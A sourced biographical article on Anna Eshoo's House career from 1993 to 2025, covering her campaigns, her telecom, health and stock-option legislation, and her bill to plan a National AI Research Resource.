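# Anna Eshoo: Silicon Valley's representative in Congress, 1993 to 2025

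## From San Mateo County politics to the House, 1978 to 2002

Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, represented part of California's Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. She sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee for all but her first two years. The committee handles health, communications, energy and consumer protection. Toward the end of her tenure she also wrote bills on artificial intelligence. She was born in New Britain, Connecticut, in 1942, moved to California, and earned an associate degree in 1975 from Cañada College, a community college in Redwood City. In 1978 she was running the Democratic Party in San Mateo County.

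### The district

Her district covered the southern end of the San Francisco Peninsula. The *Congressional Directory for the 105th Congress* (1997) lists Redwood City, Menlo Park, Palo Alto, Mountain View, Sunnyvale and Cupertino among its towns, along with Stanford University and the coast around Half Moon Bay. The district had 571,131 residents in 1990. Hewlett-Packard had its headquarters in Palo Alto and Apple in Cupertino, and many of the venture capitalists who funded younger companies worked from one office park on Sand Hill Road, in the hills above Stanford.

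Eshoo represented only part of Silicon Valley. According to National Journal, three House districts divided it in 2000, and Intel and IBM were among the biggest employers in the one next to hers. California redraws its districts after each census, so her seat has had three numbers. According to California Community Colleges' *Rep. Anna G. Eshoo*, it was the 14th district from 1993 to 2013, the 18th until 2023 and the 16th until she left.

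Eshoo's seat was influential because her committee work matched her district. According to SNAC's *Eshoo, Anna, 1942-*, the San Jose Mercury News named her one of the Valley's ten most powerful women, citing her place on the committees responsible for the internet and biotechnology.

### How a House member gets something into law

Any of the 435 House members can introduce a bill, but most bills never become law. The Speaker refers each one to the committee or committees that cover its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. The ranking member leads the minority party's members and can bargain with the chair but can't set the agenda. A committee that approves a bill "reports" it to the full House, which may not take it up. The Senate has to pass the same text, so a sponsor often looks for a senator to introduce a matching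 version, called a companion bill.

Many bills become law only after their sponsors get the text added to a larger bill that is going to pass anyway, often a spending bill. The original bill dies in committee, which makes credit hard to assign. In Roll Call's *Anna Eshoo looks back on 32 years in Congress* (2024), Eshoo said that five presidents had signed 68 of her bills. Asked to pick one, she named a provision of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Disabled people had told her at a hearing about "the cap", a dollar limit in the fine print of insurance policies. Many of them reached it early in life and then had no coverage at all. She introduced a bill against the cap and reintroduced it for years, with no interest from Republicans or from John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the committee. It eventually became part of the 2010 law, so her total of 68 includes text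 that passed inside other people's bills.

### Party chair and county supervisor

San Mateo County was not safely Democratic when Eshoo started in politics. Daily Kos (2023) dates her four years as county party chair from 1978 and notes that Ronald Reagan beat Jimmy Carter there by 49 to 37 percent in 1980. (A student-newspaper profile, *Eshoo attempts to retain House seat* (1998), puts her election as chair in 1980, but most biographies give 1978 to 1982.) She was the first woman to hold the job. She also sat on the Democratic National Committee, the party's national governing body, from 1980 to 1992. In 1981 and 1982 she was chief of staff to Leo McCarthy, then speaker pro tempore of the California State Assembly, the chamber's deputy presiding officer.

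In 1982 Eshoo won a seat on the San Mateo County Board of Supervisors, which she held for ten years, serving as board president in 1986. A California board of supervisors is both the legislature and the executive of its county. It funds the county hospital and public health department, and controls building outside city limits.

In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford U.S. Representative Anna Eshoo on polarization, partisanship and policy* (2022), Eshoo said health care was her portfolio on the board. She said she led the efforts to create the Health Plan of San Mateo, a public insurer for low-income residents, and to rebuild the county hospital and public health department, and that her land-use work protected the county's coast. This is her own account, given thirty years later, and she would have needed her colleagues' votes to do these things. San Mateo County's official profile, *Anna Eshoo*,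 covers her work in Congress in some detail but gives only the dates of her decade on the board. The emphasis on health does fit her later career, since health policy was one reason she gave for running for Congress and a large part of her work there.

### The campaigns of 1988 and 1992

Eshoo first ran for the House in 1988, in what was then the 12th district. The district usually elected independent-minded Republicans, such as Pete McCloskey, who had tried to stop Richard Nixon's renomination in 1972. The incumbent, Ernest Konnyu, was a first-term conservative who had fallen out with the technology executives in his own party. Former aides had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Republicans Mobilize to Oust Conservative GOP Congressman Konnyu* described how Hewlett-Packard's co-founder David Packard, Apple's chairman John Sculley and Sand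 Hill Road investors backed a challenger, the Stanford law professor and economist Tom Campbell.

In the June primaries, Campbell beat Konnyu for the Republican nomination, and Eshoo won the five-way Democratic race with 43.1 percent to runner-up Jim Garrison's 37.1. The Los Angeles Times' *Konnyu Beaten After One Term; GOP Picks Two for House Seats* credited Campbell's win in part to unusually strong support from the region's business leaders. His win probably hurt Eshoo, because she now faced a moderate with Stanford credentials and financial backing from Silicon Valley instead of a damaged incumbent.

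She also had money, with campaign receipts of $1,092,769, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Report of the Audit Division on Anna Eshoo for Congress* (1991). At least $61,128 of that came in the second half of 1988 through EMILY's List, which collects and forwards donations to Democratic women candidates who support abortion rights. The auditors found that her committee had failed to report $73,687 from EMILY's List and Peace PAC as money received through an intermediary. They also found $6,800 in contributions over the legal limit. The committee amended its filings and listed the excess as debt, and the auditors recommended no further action.

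Campbell won in November by 51.7 percent to Eshoo's 46.0, a margin of nearly six points, or 14,861 votes. A Libertarian took the rest. Eshoo has since remembered the race as closer, telling Hinchliffe (2018), in *Anna Eshoo, the First in Congress to Hear Blasey Ford’s Story*, that she had lost "by two points" and had turned a Republican district into a toss-up.

Four years later Campbell gave up the seat to run for the Senate, and redistricting turned much of the old 12th into the 14th. Eshoo gave Hinchliffe several reasons for trying again: the excitement of new technology in the Valley, a job she wanted to finish, and a decade of county health policy work that she thought she could take further in Congress. An "added incentive" was Anita Hill, the law professor who had told the Senate in 1991 that the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had sexually harassed her. So many women ran in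 1992 that journalists called it the Year of the Woman.

The primary that year was harder for Eshoo than the general election. She took 40.5 percent among the eight Democrats listed in the returns, 3,143 votes ahead of Ted Lempert. Tom Nolan, a colleague on the county board, came third. In November she beat another San Mateo County supervisor, the Republican Tom Huening, by 56.7 percent to 39.0 percent.

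Eshoo won the election on November 3, 1992, and took office in January 1993, so her service runs from 1993. In her retirement message, printed in Hubbard (2023), *Congresswoman Anna Eshoo announces she will not seek re-election*, she called herself the "first Democrat and first woman to ever represent this distinguished congressional district." That description depends on what counts as the district. McCloskey, Ed Zschau, Konnyu and Campbell, who represented the Stanford area before her, were all Republican men. But Konnyu's 12th District stretched south to Gilroy and into Santa Cruz County, while the 14th District that elected Eshoo lay within San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, and the lines moved more than once again before she wrote the message.

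### The first terms

As a freshman, Eshoo sat on the committees for science and for merchant shipping and fisheries. The 1998 student-newspaper profile credits her with a large part in securing money in 1993 for the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a federal physics laboratory on university land. That year she also voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Labor unions fought her over the vote, and she has revisited it more publicly than any other. "I can't say I regret the vote, but I question it," she told Roll Call in 2024, thinking of towns that had lost their industries.

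She also took up a complaint from breast cancer survivors she met in her first term, whose insurers classed breast reconstruction as cosmetic surgery and would not pay for it. She told Hinchliffe that she wrote the law that ended this practice.

Eshoo moved to the Energy and Commerce Committee, then called the Commerce Committee, in January 1995. Republicans had just won the House for the first time in forty years, and she spent the next twelve years in the minority, with no say over which bills the committee considered. Her own seat was never in much danger. JoinCalifornia records 120,713 votes for her in the Republican landslide of 1994, or 60.6 percent, and by 2000 her share had passed 70 percent. Ben Brink, the Republican who lost to her in 1994 and 1996, told the student newspaper in 1998 that "she certainly listens to her constituents."

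### The electronic-signature laws

The legislation most often associated with Eshoo's first decade in Congress deals with electronic signatures. In the mid-1990s people could fill in a form on a computer, but many laws and agency rules required a signed document, and nobody could be sure that an electronic signature would count. People printed forms or collected them from a government office, then signed them in ink and mailed them.

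The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation described several kinds of electronic signature in its report *Government Paperwork Elimination Act* (1998). A name typed at the bottom of an e-mail offers no security, and a scanned image of a handwritten signature is easy to copy onto another document. Fingerprints and retina scans are safer. So are "digital signatures", which usually rely on encryption. The signer locks the message with a secret key, and a trusted third party certifies that the key belongs to that person. Requiring digital signatures by law would have favored the companies that sold them, while accepting any method would have left agencies to judge what was secure enough.

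Eshoo acted early, introducing the Electronic Commerce Enhancement Act with Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana Republican, on November 9, 1997. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers push for electronic signature use* (1998), the bill would have required federal agencies to put their forms online and be able to receive them back, filled in and digitally signed. Tauzin was a shrewd choice for a member of the minority because he chaired one of the subcommittees that would handle the bill. But the bill stalled after picking up 16 cosponsors and going to two committees and their subcommittees, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2991*.

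The idea advanced in the Senate instead. In May 1998 Spencer Abraham, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Government Paperwork Elimination Act* (1998). At least one provision looks borrowed, since both bills require the same Commerce Department official, in nearly the same words, to run an "ongoing study" of how digital signatures enhance electronic commerce. The Senate committee then rewrote Abraham's text. His original had relied on digital signatures, with accredited third parties insured against their own mistakes. The new version covered "electronic signatures" of any kind and required the government not to favor one industry or technology. It also gave agencies five years instead of three to accept forms electronically.

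In October 1998, the Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) shows, Senator John McCain offered the paperwork measure on Abraham's behalf as an amendment to an unrelated bill on internet taxes. Congress put that bill into its year-end spending package, which President Clinton signed on October 21. The *Government Paperwork Elimination Act* as the U.S. Congress enacted it opens with the same change to federal information policy as the *Government Paperwork Elimination Act* as the U.S. Senate passed it. Its most lasting rule, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105–277* (1998), is that nobody may deny legal force to records or signatures made under the law's procedures because they are electronic.

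The law's wording came from Abraham's bill, and the Senate committee's report never mentions Eshoo. She is more fairly called the law's originator than its author, the term some summaries use. Walter Houser, a Cabinet agency webmaster who followed the bill, wrote in Route Fifty's *GPEA is a giant step toward hassle-free government* (1998) that it was based on legislation "originally proposed by Rep. Anna Eshoo."

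How much the law changed is also debatable. Houser ranked it with the major federal technology statutes of the previous thirty years, but doubted that the government would meet its deadlines because agencies had quarreled over encryption for two decades. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, said that most of the Senate committee's version would write existing policy into law and that the bill might speed things up "at a few agencies." These views could both be right if the law's value lay more in legal certainty than in new technology.

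The 1998 act covered only dealings with the federal government. Two companies signing a contract over the internet still depended on state law, which varied. Some states recognized electronic signatures only on documents filed with public bodies, or only on certain types of documents, such as court papers and medical records. In 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, usually called E-SIGN, set a national rule that a contract doesn't lose its legal force merely because the parties signed it electronically.

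Eshoo has a weaker claim to authorship of E-SIGN. Tom Bliley, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced the House bill that carried the E-SIGN name with five cosponsors, not including Eshoo. *The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (House Committee on Commerce, 1999) records that she was present when Tauzin's subcommittee took testimony on the bill on June 9, 1999. The following year the House took up a Senate bill on the same subject, the Millennium Digital Commerce Act, whose text appears in the Congressional Record. Negotiators from the two chambers settled the final wording, and Clinton signed the bill on June 30, 2000. Eshoo's part in E-SIGN is better described as early advocacy than authorship, because she had been arguing for electronic signatures since 1997, before most of the people whose names are on the bill.

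## Communications and health policy on the Energy and Commerce Committee, 2003 to 2024

Between 2003 and 2024, Democrats controlled the House for only eight years, from 2007 through 2010 and from 2019 through 2022. Eshoo introduced her best-known communications bills in the first period and chaired a subcommittee in the second. In the other years she needed Republican support to advance a bill, which is partly why some of her ideas became law in a weaker form than she wanted.

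### Dig once

After electronic signatures, the idea most closely linked with Eshoo is "dig once". Road crews lay empty plastic pipe, called conduit, while the ground is open, so that internet companies can later thread fiber-optic cable through it without digging again. The cable is cheap compared with the cost of burying it. On May 14, 2009, Eshoo introduced the Broadband Conduit Deployment Act, which would have made states install conduit during certain highway projects. She said in Next TV's *Eshoo Introduces Broadband Conduit Deployment Act* that digging up and repaving roads made up over half the cost of laying broadband lines. The bill had seven Democratic cosponsors, according to ProPublica, but it stopped at the highways subcommittee of the Transportation Committee, where she had no seat.

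Estimates of the savings vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Federal Highway Administration's figure of up to 90 percent, which Benton Institute's *Dig once* repeats, is what an internet company saves if the conduit is already there, and it leaves out the cost of the conduit. Eshoo and three other Democrats requested a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. *Planning and Flexibility Are Key to Effectively Deploying Broadband Conduit* (2012) gives figures for conduit and fiber together. One state's officials and an engineering study for San Francisco put the saving from combining the installation with road work at 25 to 33 percent. Utah's transportation department estimated about 15.5 percent per mile on rural projects.

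The auditors also heard good arguments against a mandate. Virginia laid spare conduit in a highway interchange in 1998 and earned nothing from it for ten years, because local carriers' customers, largely federal agencies and contractors, often wanted the carriers to own their lines. California had conduit from the 1990s that was still empty. Many highway projects cover only a mile or two, so a mandate could leave short pieces of pipe that connect to nothing. None of the states and cities in the study required conduit in all road construction. Officials at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, preferred to require an assessment of whether each project needed conduit.

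Congress ended up closer to those officials' position than to Eshoo's. By 2015 she had a Republican partner, Greg Walden of Oregon, and some free-market support. TechFreedom (2015), a think tank usually wary of regulation, thought conduit would add about 1 percent to the cost of a road project. In the auditors' Utah example the increase was 7 percent, though that included the fiber. A version of dig once passed in a 2018 spending law. Her office's announcement described her policy as a mandate, and some news outlets reported it that way, but Eggerton pointed out in *'Dig Once' Now Policy, Not Mandate. You Dig?* that the text says nothing in it "establishes a mandate or requirement" to install anything.

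The 2018 law and the highway agency's 2021 rule require each state to name a broadband coordinator, register interested internet companies and tell them about planned road works. GAO's *Broadband Infrastructure* (2026) found that 46 of 52 state and territorial respondents had a coordinator and that over half had fully set up the registration and notice systems. The highway agency can't withhold money from a state that ignores the rule and doesn't track which states comply. Respondents told the auditors that the effect on broadband was not well known.

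In a 2019 statement to the House transportation committee, Eshoo called the 2018 provision a "preliminary version" of her policy. She and David McKinley, a West Virginia Republican, tried again to pass a requirement, and the committee adopted their text as part of a 2020 highway bill, according to the Benton Institute's *Reps. Eshoo, McKinley Announce Nationwide Dig Once Act of 2020* (2020). It did not become law.

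Some states have gone further than Congress. Utah requires conduit whenever it builds or widens a road, and Broadband Breakfast's *Vanderbilt Report Argues for 'Dig Once' Policies to Reduce Fiber Instillation Costs* (2026) puts Utah's fiber coverage at 62.5 percent, against 49 percent nationally. This correlation doesn't show that the requirement increased coverage, because a state that favors fiber is likely both to pass such a law and to build more fiber anyway. It is also hard to say how many governments took the idea from Eshoo, though she was advocating it in Congress before most of them acted.

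### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. On July 31, 2009, Eshoo and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Internet Freedom Preservation Act of 2009* to make it law. Under the bill, a provider could not block or degrade lawful content, charge a website for reaching the provider's customers, or sell one site priority over others. The bill's findings justified these rules on the grounds that most households could choose between only two wired providers, the cable company and the telephone company, and that both had a financial interest in favoring their own services.

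The main difficulty was congestion, because providers have to manage busy networks. In 2009 much of the argument was about large files that users sent directly to each other. The bill allowed a management practice only if it served "a critically important interest" and restricted consumers as little as possible. According to Next TV's *Reps. Markey and Eshoo Introduce Internet Freedom Preservation Act* (2009), this wording echoed the language of speech regulation. Supporters wanted a strict test because they thought providers would use "network management" as an excuse to favor paying partners. The test seems severe for an engineer dealing with a crowded network, and the bill left the FCC to work out the details.

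The bill attracted 27 cosponsors, all Democrats, and ProPublica's *H.R.3458* shows no action on it after September 2009. The FCC tried to get the same result by regulation, but its rules were repealed and restored as the presidency changed parties. On January 2, 2025, the day before Eshoo left office, a federal appeals court struck down the most recent set. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025), the judges held that the existing Communications Act did not let the FCC regulate internet service as it regulates telephone companies. The 2009 bill would have avoided this problem by writing the duties into the act. Free Press's *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that supporters of the rules had decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court and would look for other federal and state solutions.

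### The 2014 contest with Frank Pallone

Eshoo became ranking member of the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology in January 2011, the first woman to hold the post. The committee's Democrats chose her over Bobby Rush of Illinois, 14 to 9, according to Next TV's *Eshoo Elected Ranking Member of House Communications Subcommittee*. Rush was senior to her and had the support of the Congressional Black Caucus, but he had opposed net neutrality. King (2011), in *Open Web Activists Applaud Rep. Eshoo's Victory on Capitol Hill*, also noted recent criticism of his ties to the telecommunications industry.

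Three years later Eshoo again sought a post ahead of a more senior colleague, this time as the top Democrat on the full committee. The post was opening because Henry Waxman of California had announced his retirement in January 2014. Frank Pallone of New Jersey ranked third among the committee's Democrats and Eshoo fifth. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader and a close friend, endorsed Eshoo in February, although party leaders usually stay neutral in these races. In *Pelosi Dear Colleague*, Pelosi (2014) praised Eshoo's part in the Innovation Agenda, a Democratic program for research and science education, and her eight years on the Intelligence Committee.

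The party's steering committee, which Pelosi chaired, recommended Eshoo 30 to 19 (CBS News, *Pelosi's ally loses bid for top spot on Energy Committee*). Pallone's supporters took the question to all House Democrats, who chose him 100 to 90 the next day, November 19.

Roll Call's *Pallone Defeats Eshoo for Energy and Commerce Slot (Updated)* (2014) called the result a triumph for seniority and a blow to Pelosi. Most Black Caucus members fought hard for Pallone because they saw seniority as the best protection against being passed over for leadership posts. Rush called seniority "the most powerful weapon that we have." Others resented Pelosi's involvement, and Bill Pascrell, a New Jersey colleague of Pallone's, said one could argue that "she overdid it." Pelosi's support probably gained Eshoo some votes and lost her others. Eshoo would have won if six votes had gone the other way, so it's hard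 to say that any one factor decided the result.

The loss mattered more in 2019, when Democrats retook the House and Pallone became chair of the full committee, a job that would probably have been Eshoo's. By then she had shifted her focus to health. She gave up the communications post in January 2017, after six years, saying in Next TV's *Doyle Named Ranking Member on Communications* that such a privilege was "something to be shared, not hoarded." She stayed on that subcommittee and joined the one on health.

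### Pandemic preparedness

Eshoo had already written an important piece of health law while her party was in the minority. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield to develop drugs and vaccines against biological weapons and other threats, but two years later it was making little progress. This was partly because a company might spend years testing an anthrax vaccine that only the government would ever buy, and it needed money well before it had a finished product.

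In June 2006 Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill with Eshoo to create the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency that would pay for this middle stage. The House passed it by voice vote, according to ProPublica. Negotiators then merged it with a broader Senate bill, according to CIDRAP News' *Congress passes public health preparedness bill*, and the House cleared the result early on December 9. President Bush signed it ten days later as the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Besides creating BARDA, the act authorized money through 2011 for preparing for bioterrorism and other public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*.

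Congress has renewed the law twice, in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by earlier emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Eshoo and Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the House bill for the second renewal in July 2018. President Trump signed the final version in June 2019, about six months before the first reports of covid-19. BARDA was ready to pay for vaccines when the pandemic began, and it funded several, including Moderna's and Johnson & Johnson's. The vaccines also depended on emergency money and decades of research, so it would be too much to credit Eshoo with them.

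Some of the law's authorities lapsed in September 2023, and Congress had not passed a third full reauthorization when she retired. Her continuing interest in biological threats led to a 2022 letter about AI and biosecurity.

### Leading the Health Subcommittee

Eshoo chaired the Health Subcommittee from January 2019 to January 2023 and was its ranking member for her last two years. The subcommittee handles most federal health law outside the tax code, including drug approval, public health and much of Medicare, the insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people.

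Her clearest achievement as chair was the law behind the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or ARPA-H. President Biden proposed the agency in 2021. He modeled it on the Pentagon's research agency, which gives program managers money and a few years to attempt something difficult. Most federal medical research instead goes through panels of scientists who tend to prefer safer projects. Eshoo introduced the House bill that October, and the House passed it in June 2022 by 336 to 85. Congress had already provided the first $1 billion in a spending law, so the agency existed before the House voted on her bill. Another spending law gave it a permanent legal basis that December.

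Eshoo wanted the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) to be independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, so that it would not adopt NIH's way of working. The final law put ARPA-H inside NIH, but the ARPA-H director reports to the health secretary, which gave Eshoo some of what she wanted.

She had a smaller part in letting Medicare negotiate drug prices. Pallone sponsored the House bill, and Eshoo's subcommittee held a hearing on it in September 2019. The House passed it that December, but the Senate never took it up. A narrower version became law in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and the first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026.

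### Stock options

Eshoo twice took up causes that mattered a great deal to companies in and around her district, and both times she argued that the real beneficiaries were other people.

Stock options let employees buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Young technology companies with little cash used them to hire people. Companies disclosed options in their accounts but did not have to deduct their value from profits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, wanted to require the deduction. In 2004 Eshoo was the lead Democratic sponsor of a bill from Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican, to block that requirement.

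IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004) describes a bill that would have required companies to deduct only the options of their five top officers and delayed any new rule for at least a year for a study of its economic effects. The bill also excluded volatility, the swings in a share's price, from the valuation. An option is valuable mainly because the share price might rise a long way, so leaving volatility out would have given even the executives' options a low value.

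Paul Kanjorski, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the opposition in the debate of July 20, 2004. He said Congress had bullied FASB out of the same reform a decade earlier and had contributed to the accounting scandals that followed. Nearly 600 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, were already deducting options voluntarily or planning to. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, in Eshoo's district, had voted in favor of doing so. Kanjorski also cited a study by Texas A&M economists, which found that companies whose chief executives held options worth 52 times their salary were 70 percent more likely to have to correct their accounts. Paul Gillmor, an Ohio Republican, added that the rule would still let companies issue options and only made them report the cost honestly.

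Eshoo replied that 14.6 million workers held options and that management had only about 15 percent of them. She argued that ordinary employees, who could not negotiate their pay with the board as executives could, would lose out if companies ended their option plans in order to protect reported profits. In *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 3574, Stock Option Accounting Reform Act*, Eshoo (2004) also called the cost of options "highly speculative" and hard to measure.

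Her argument about ordinary employees is somewhat persuasive. The Texas A&M finding concerned chief executives, whose options the bill would have counted, though at a low value. But she never really answered Gillmor. If a company would cancel a benefit merely because investors could see its cost in the profit figure, investors had probably been misjudging that cost before.

The House passed the bill by 312 to 111. ProPublica's *House Vote 397* shows that Democrats split 115 to 88 in favor and that Pelosi supported the bill. It died in the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman had already written that Congress should "stay out of FASB's rulemaking". FASB issued its rule that December. Technology companies kept paying staff in shares, although many switched from options to outright grants of stock.

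### Twelve years for biological drugs

Eshoo had more success with biological drugs, or biologics, which manufacturers make in living cells instead of by chemical synthesis. Many cancer and arthritis drugs are biologics, which are often very expensive. A 1984 law had created a quick route to market for generic copies of ordinary drugs, but biologics had no such route. By 2009 most of Congress agreed that they needed one but fought over how long the original maker should be protected from copies, regardless of its patents.

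Waxman, who then chaired the committee, proposed five years of exclusivity for biologicals, and President Obama proposed seven. On July 31, 2009, the same day Eshoo introduced the net neutrality bill, the committee adopted her amendment for twelve years by 47 votes to 11, according to GaBI Online's *US House panel adopts 12 years’ biologicals exclusivity* (2009). Members of both parties supported it, although the chairman and president from her own party had proposed shorter terms. Eshoo represented a biotechnology region, and KFF Health News' *Bio Manufacturers Poised To Follow Senate Victory With House Win* named Genentech, based in South San Francisco a few miles north of her district, among the companies with money at stake.

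The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, made the strongest case against her. In a 2009 report that Daily Kos (2009) quoted at length, it warned that 12 to 14 years of protection would draw research money toward low-risk work on drugs with proven mechanisms and away from new inventions for unmet needs. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, objected to the delay in cheaper drugs. A HuffPost opinion piece argued that companies could make small changes to a drug to restart its protection period, a practice called evergreening.

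Eshoo called the matter "a delicate balance" in GaBI Online's *Is US Congress poised to hinder biosimilars market entry*. She said that twelve years matched the time ordinary drugs spent on the market under patent, and that without her measure there would be no generic biologics at all. The amendment did let "any person" apply to sell a copy, according to the text that California's stem-cell research agency put before its board (CIRM 2009). But Waxman's bill would also have allowed copies, and sooner, so this was a weak argument for twelve years over five. Her safety argument was better, though it supports careful testing of copies more than a long monopoly. She had told the House that two makers' versions of a biologic never start from identical materials, and that some dangerous immune reactions appear only in trials with patients.

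The twelve-year exclusivity term became law in the Affordable Care Act in 2010 and still applies. Its effect on prices is harder to judge than either side expected, because patents often last longer. Regulators approved the arthritis drug Humira at the end of 2002, so a twelve-year term would have run out in 2014. Patents kept copies off the American market until 2023.

### The surveillance-advertising bill

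In January 2022 Eshoo challenged the advertising business, which funds much of Silicon Valley, by introducing the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey. "Surveillance advertising" was the sponsors' name for ads that companies aim at people using data about them, such as their browsing history.

According to *Schakowsky, Eshoo, Booker Introduce Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (Office of Jan Schakowsky, 2022), the bill would have barred advertising networks from using personal data to target ads, except for a broad location such as a town. It would also have barred advertisers from targeting people by race, sex, religion and similar traits, or with data bought from brokers. Ads that matched the content on the page would have stayed legal, so a shoe company could still have advertised on a running site. Eshoo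 called surveillance advertising a "toxic business model" in *Federal bill cracks down on surveillance advertising* (IAPP, 2022).

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, told Eggerton (2022) that the bill would "effectively eliminate Internet advertising in the United States" and endanger 17 million jobs. That looks exaggerated, since the bill expressly allowed one common kind of internet advertising, though nobody knew how much of the lost revenue that kind could replace. MediaPost's *Proposed Ban On Behavioral Targeting Draws Opposition From IAB, Others* reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also opposed the bill. Google, which has its headquarters in Mountain View, a city Eshoo represented, opposed it too, according to MarTech's *Google and marketing industry predictably hostile to proposed surveillance advertising ban*.

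The bill shows that Eshoo was willing to anger Google, a very large local company, but it never came close to costing Google money. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Eshoo and Schakowsky each chaired a subcommittee, and died without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023. The committee focused on a broader privacy bill, which it approved 53 to 2 in July 2022. Eshoo voted no because it would have overridden parts of California's privacy law. The broader bill never reached the House floor either.

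## How AI entered her agenda, 2020 to 2022

Eshoo's first AI proposals were about research money. In March 2020 she asked the House Appropriations Committee to fund AI research (Nelson, 2020, *Bipartisan Bill to Build Roadmap for AI Research Portal Dev’t*). In June she introduced a bill to plan a shared national supply of computing power and data for researchers. By the fall of 2022 she was also asking the White House to restrict the release of some AI models.

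### The shortage of computing power and data

Training modern AI models takes very large datasets and a great deal of computing power. In *National AI Research Resource* (2020), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), the institute's co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, wrote that universities were short of both. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing time to train one chatbot, Meena, far more than an academic project could spend, and companies and government agencies controlled most of the large datasets. Etchemendy and Li thought that researchers with privacy-protected access to Medicare records could find ways to improve health and cut costs, and that government weather data could help forecast crop yields.

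They called for a "National Research Cloud", which would give academics affordable cloud computing, government datasets and expert help. They wanted a task force from universities, government and industry to plan it.

About ten weeks later, on June 4, 2020, Eshoo proposed such a task force in a bill she introduced with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a companion bill the same day. Eshoo's bill, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), called for 12 technical experts: four from the federal government, four from universities and four from private organizations. The directors of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead the task force and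 choose the other members.

The bill directed the task force to plan the research resource but would not have created or funded it. The task force first had to judge whether the resource was feasible and advisable. Then it had to write a plan covering which agency would run the resource, who would allocate computing time, how to make government data usable, what security and privacy protections researchers would need, and where the money would come from. It had six months from the appointment of its last member to write an interim report and three more to write a final one. It would shut down 90 days after the final report.

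Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM and Microsoft all supported the bill, and they had a commercial interest in it. *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative*, in Data Center Dynamics, said the research cloud would probably run on commercial systems, so a program meant to narrow the gap between universities and large technology companies could have paid some of those companies for computing. The bill left that question to the task force and Congress.

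### Stanford's part in the idea

The idea came from Stanford, in Eshoo's district. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) traces it to Li and Etchemendy in 2019. That year their institute began organizing the leaders of 22 universities to sign a letter to the president and Congress, but it held the letter back when the pandemic started.

Stanford HAI's *Building National AI Research Resource* (2021) discloses that Stanford also lobbied for the bill. Russell Wald, who co-wrote that report, built a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups to support the bill. Li later joined the task force, according to Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research*.

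Inside Tech Media reported that the bill's sponsors also cited the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2020, the commission had recommended a similar resource to Congress, pointing to China's growing investment in AI.

Eshoo's contribution was to turn the NAIRR, a proposal from others, into a bill with support from both parties. A powerful institution in her district stood to gain from it, as is ordinary in Congress, but researchers at many other universities would have gained too.

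### From a stalled bill to a $2.6 billion plan

Her own bill went to the House Science Committee and did not advance. AIP's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* lists seven Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, and no action after the day of introduction. But Congress included the proposal in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a package of AI research measures inside the annual defense authorization bill, which became law on January 1, 2021.

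Eshoo has a much better claim to authorship here than with the electronic-signature laws. The enacted section, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, has the same division of 12 seats as her bill and nearly the same nine-part plan. Congress doubled the time for each report and added civil rights and disability groups to those the task force had to consult. In a 2024 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Speaker Rivas re SB 1047 Letter*), Eshoo and her colleagues said that they "helped to write" the larger act, which seems fair.

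The Biden administration launched the NAIRR Task Force on June 10, 2021. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, appeared in January 2023, about two months late. The task force recommended that one federal agency house the NAIRR and that an independent organization manage it day to day. Various providers would supply the computers and data, and researchers at universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses would reach them through a single website.

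The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The managing organization would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million.

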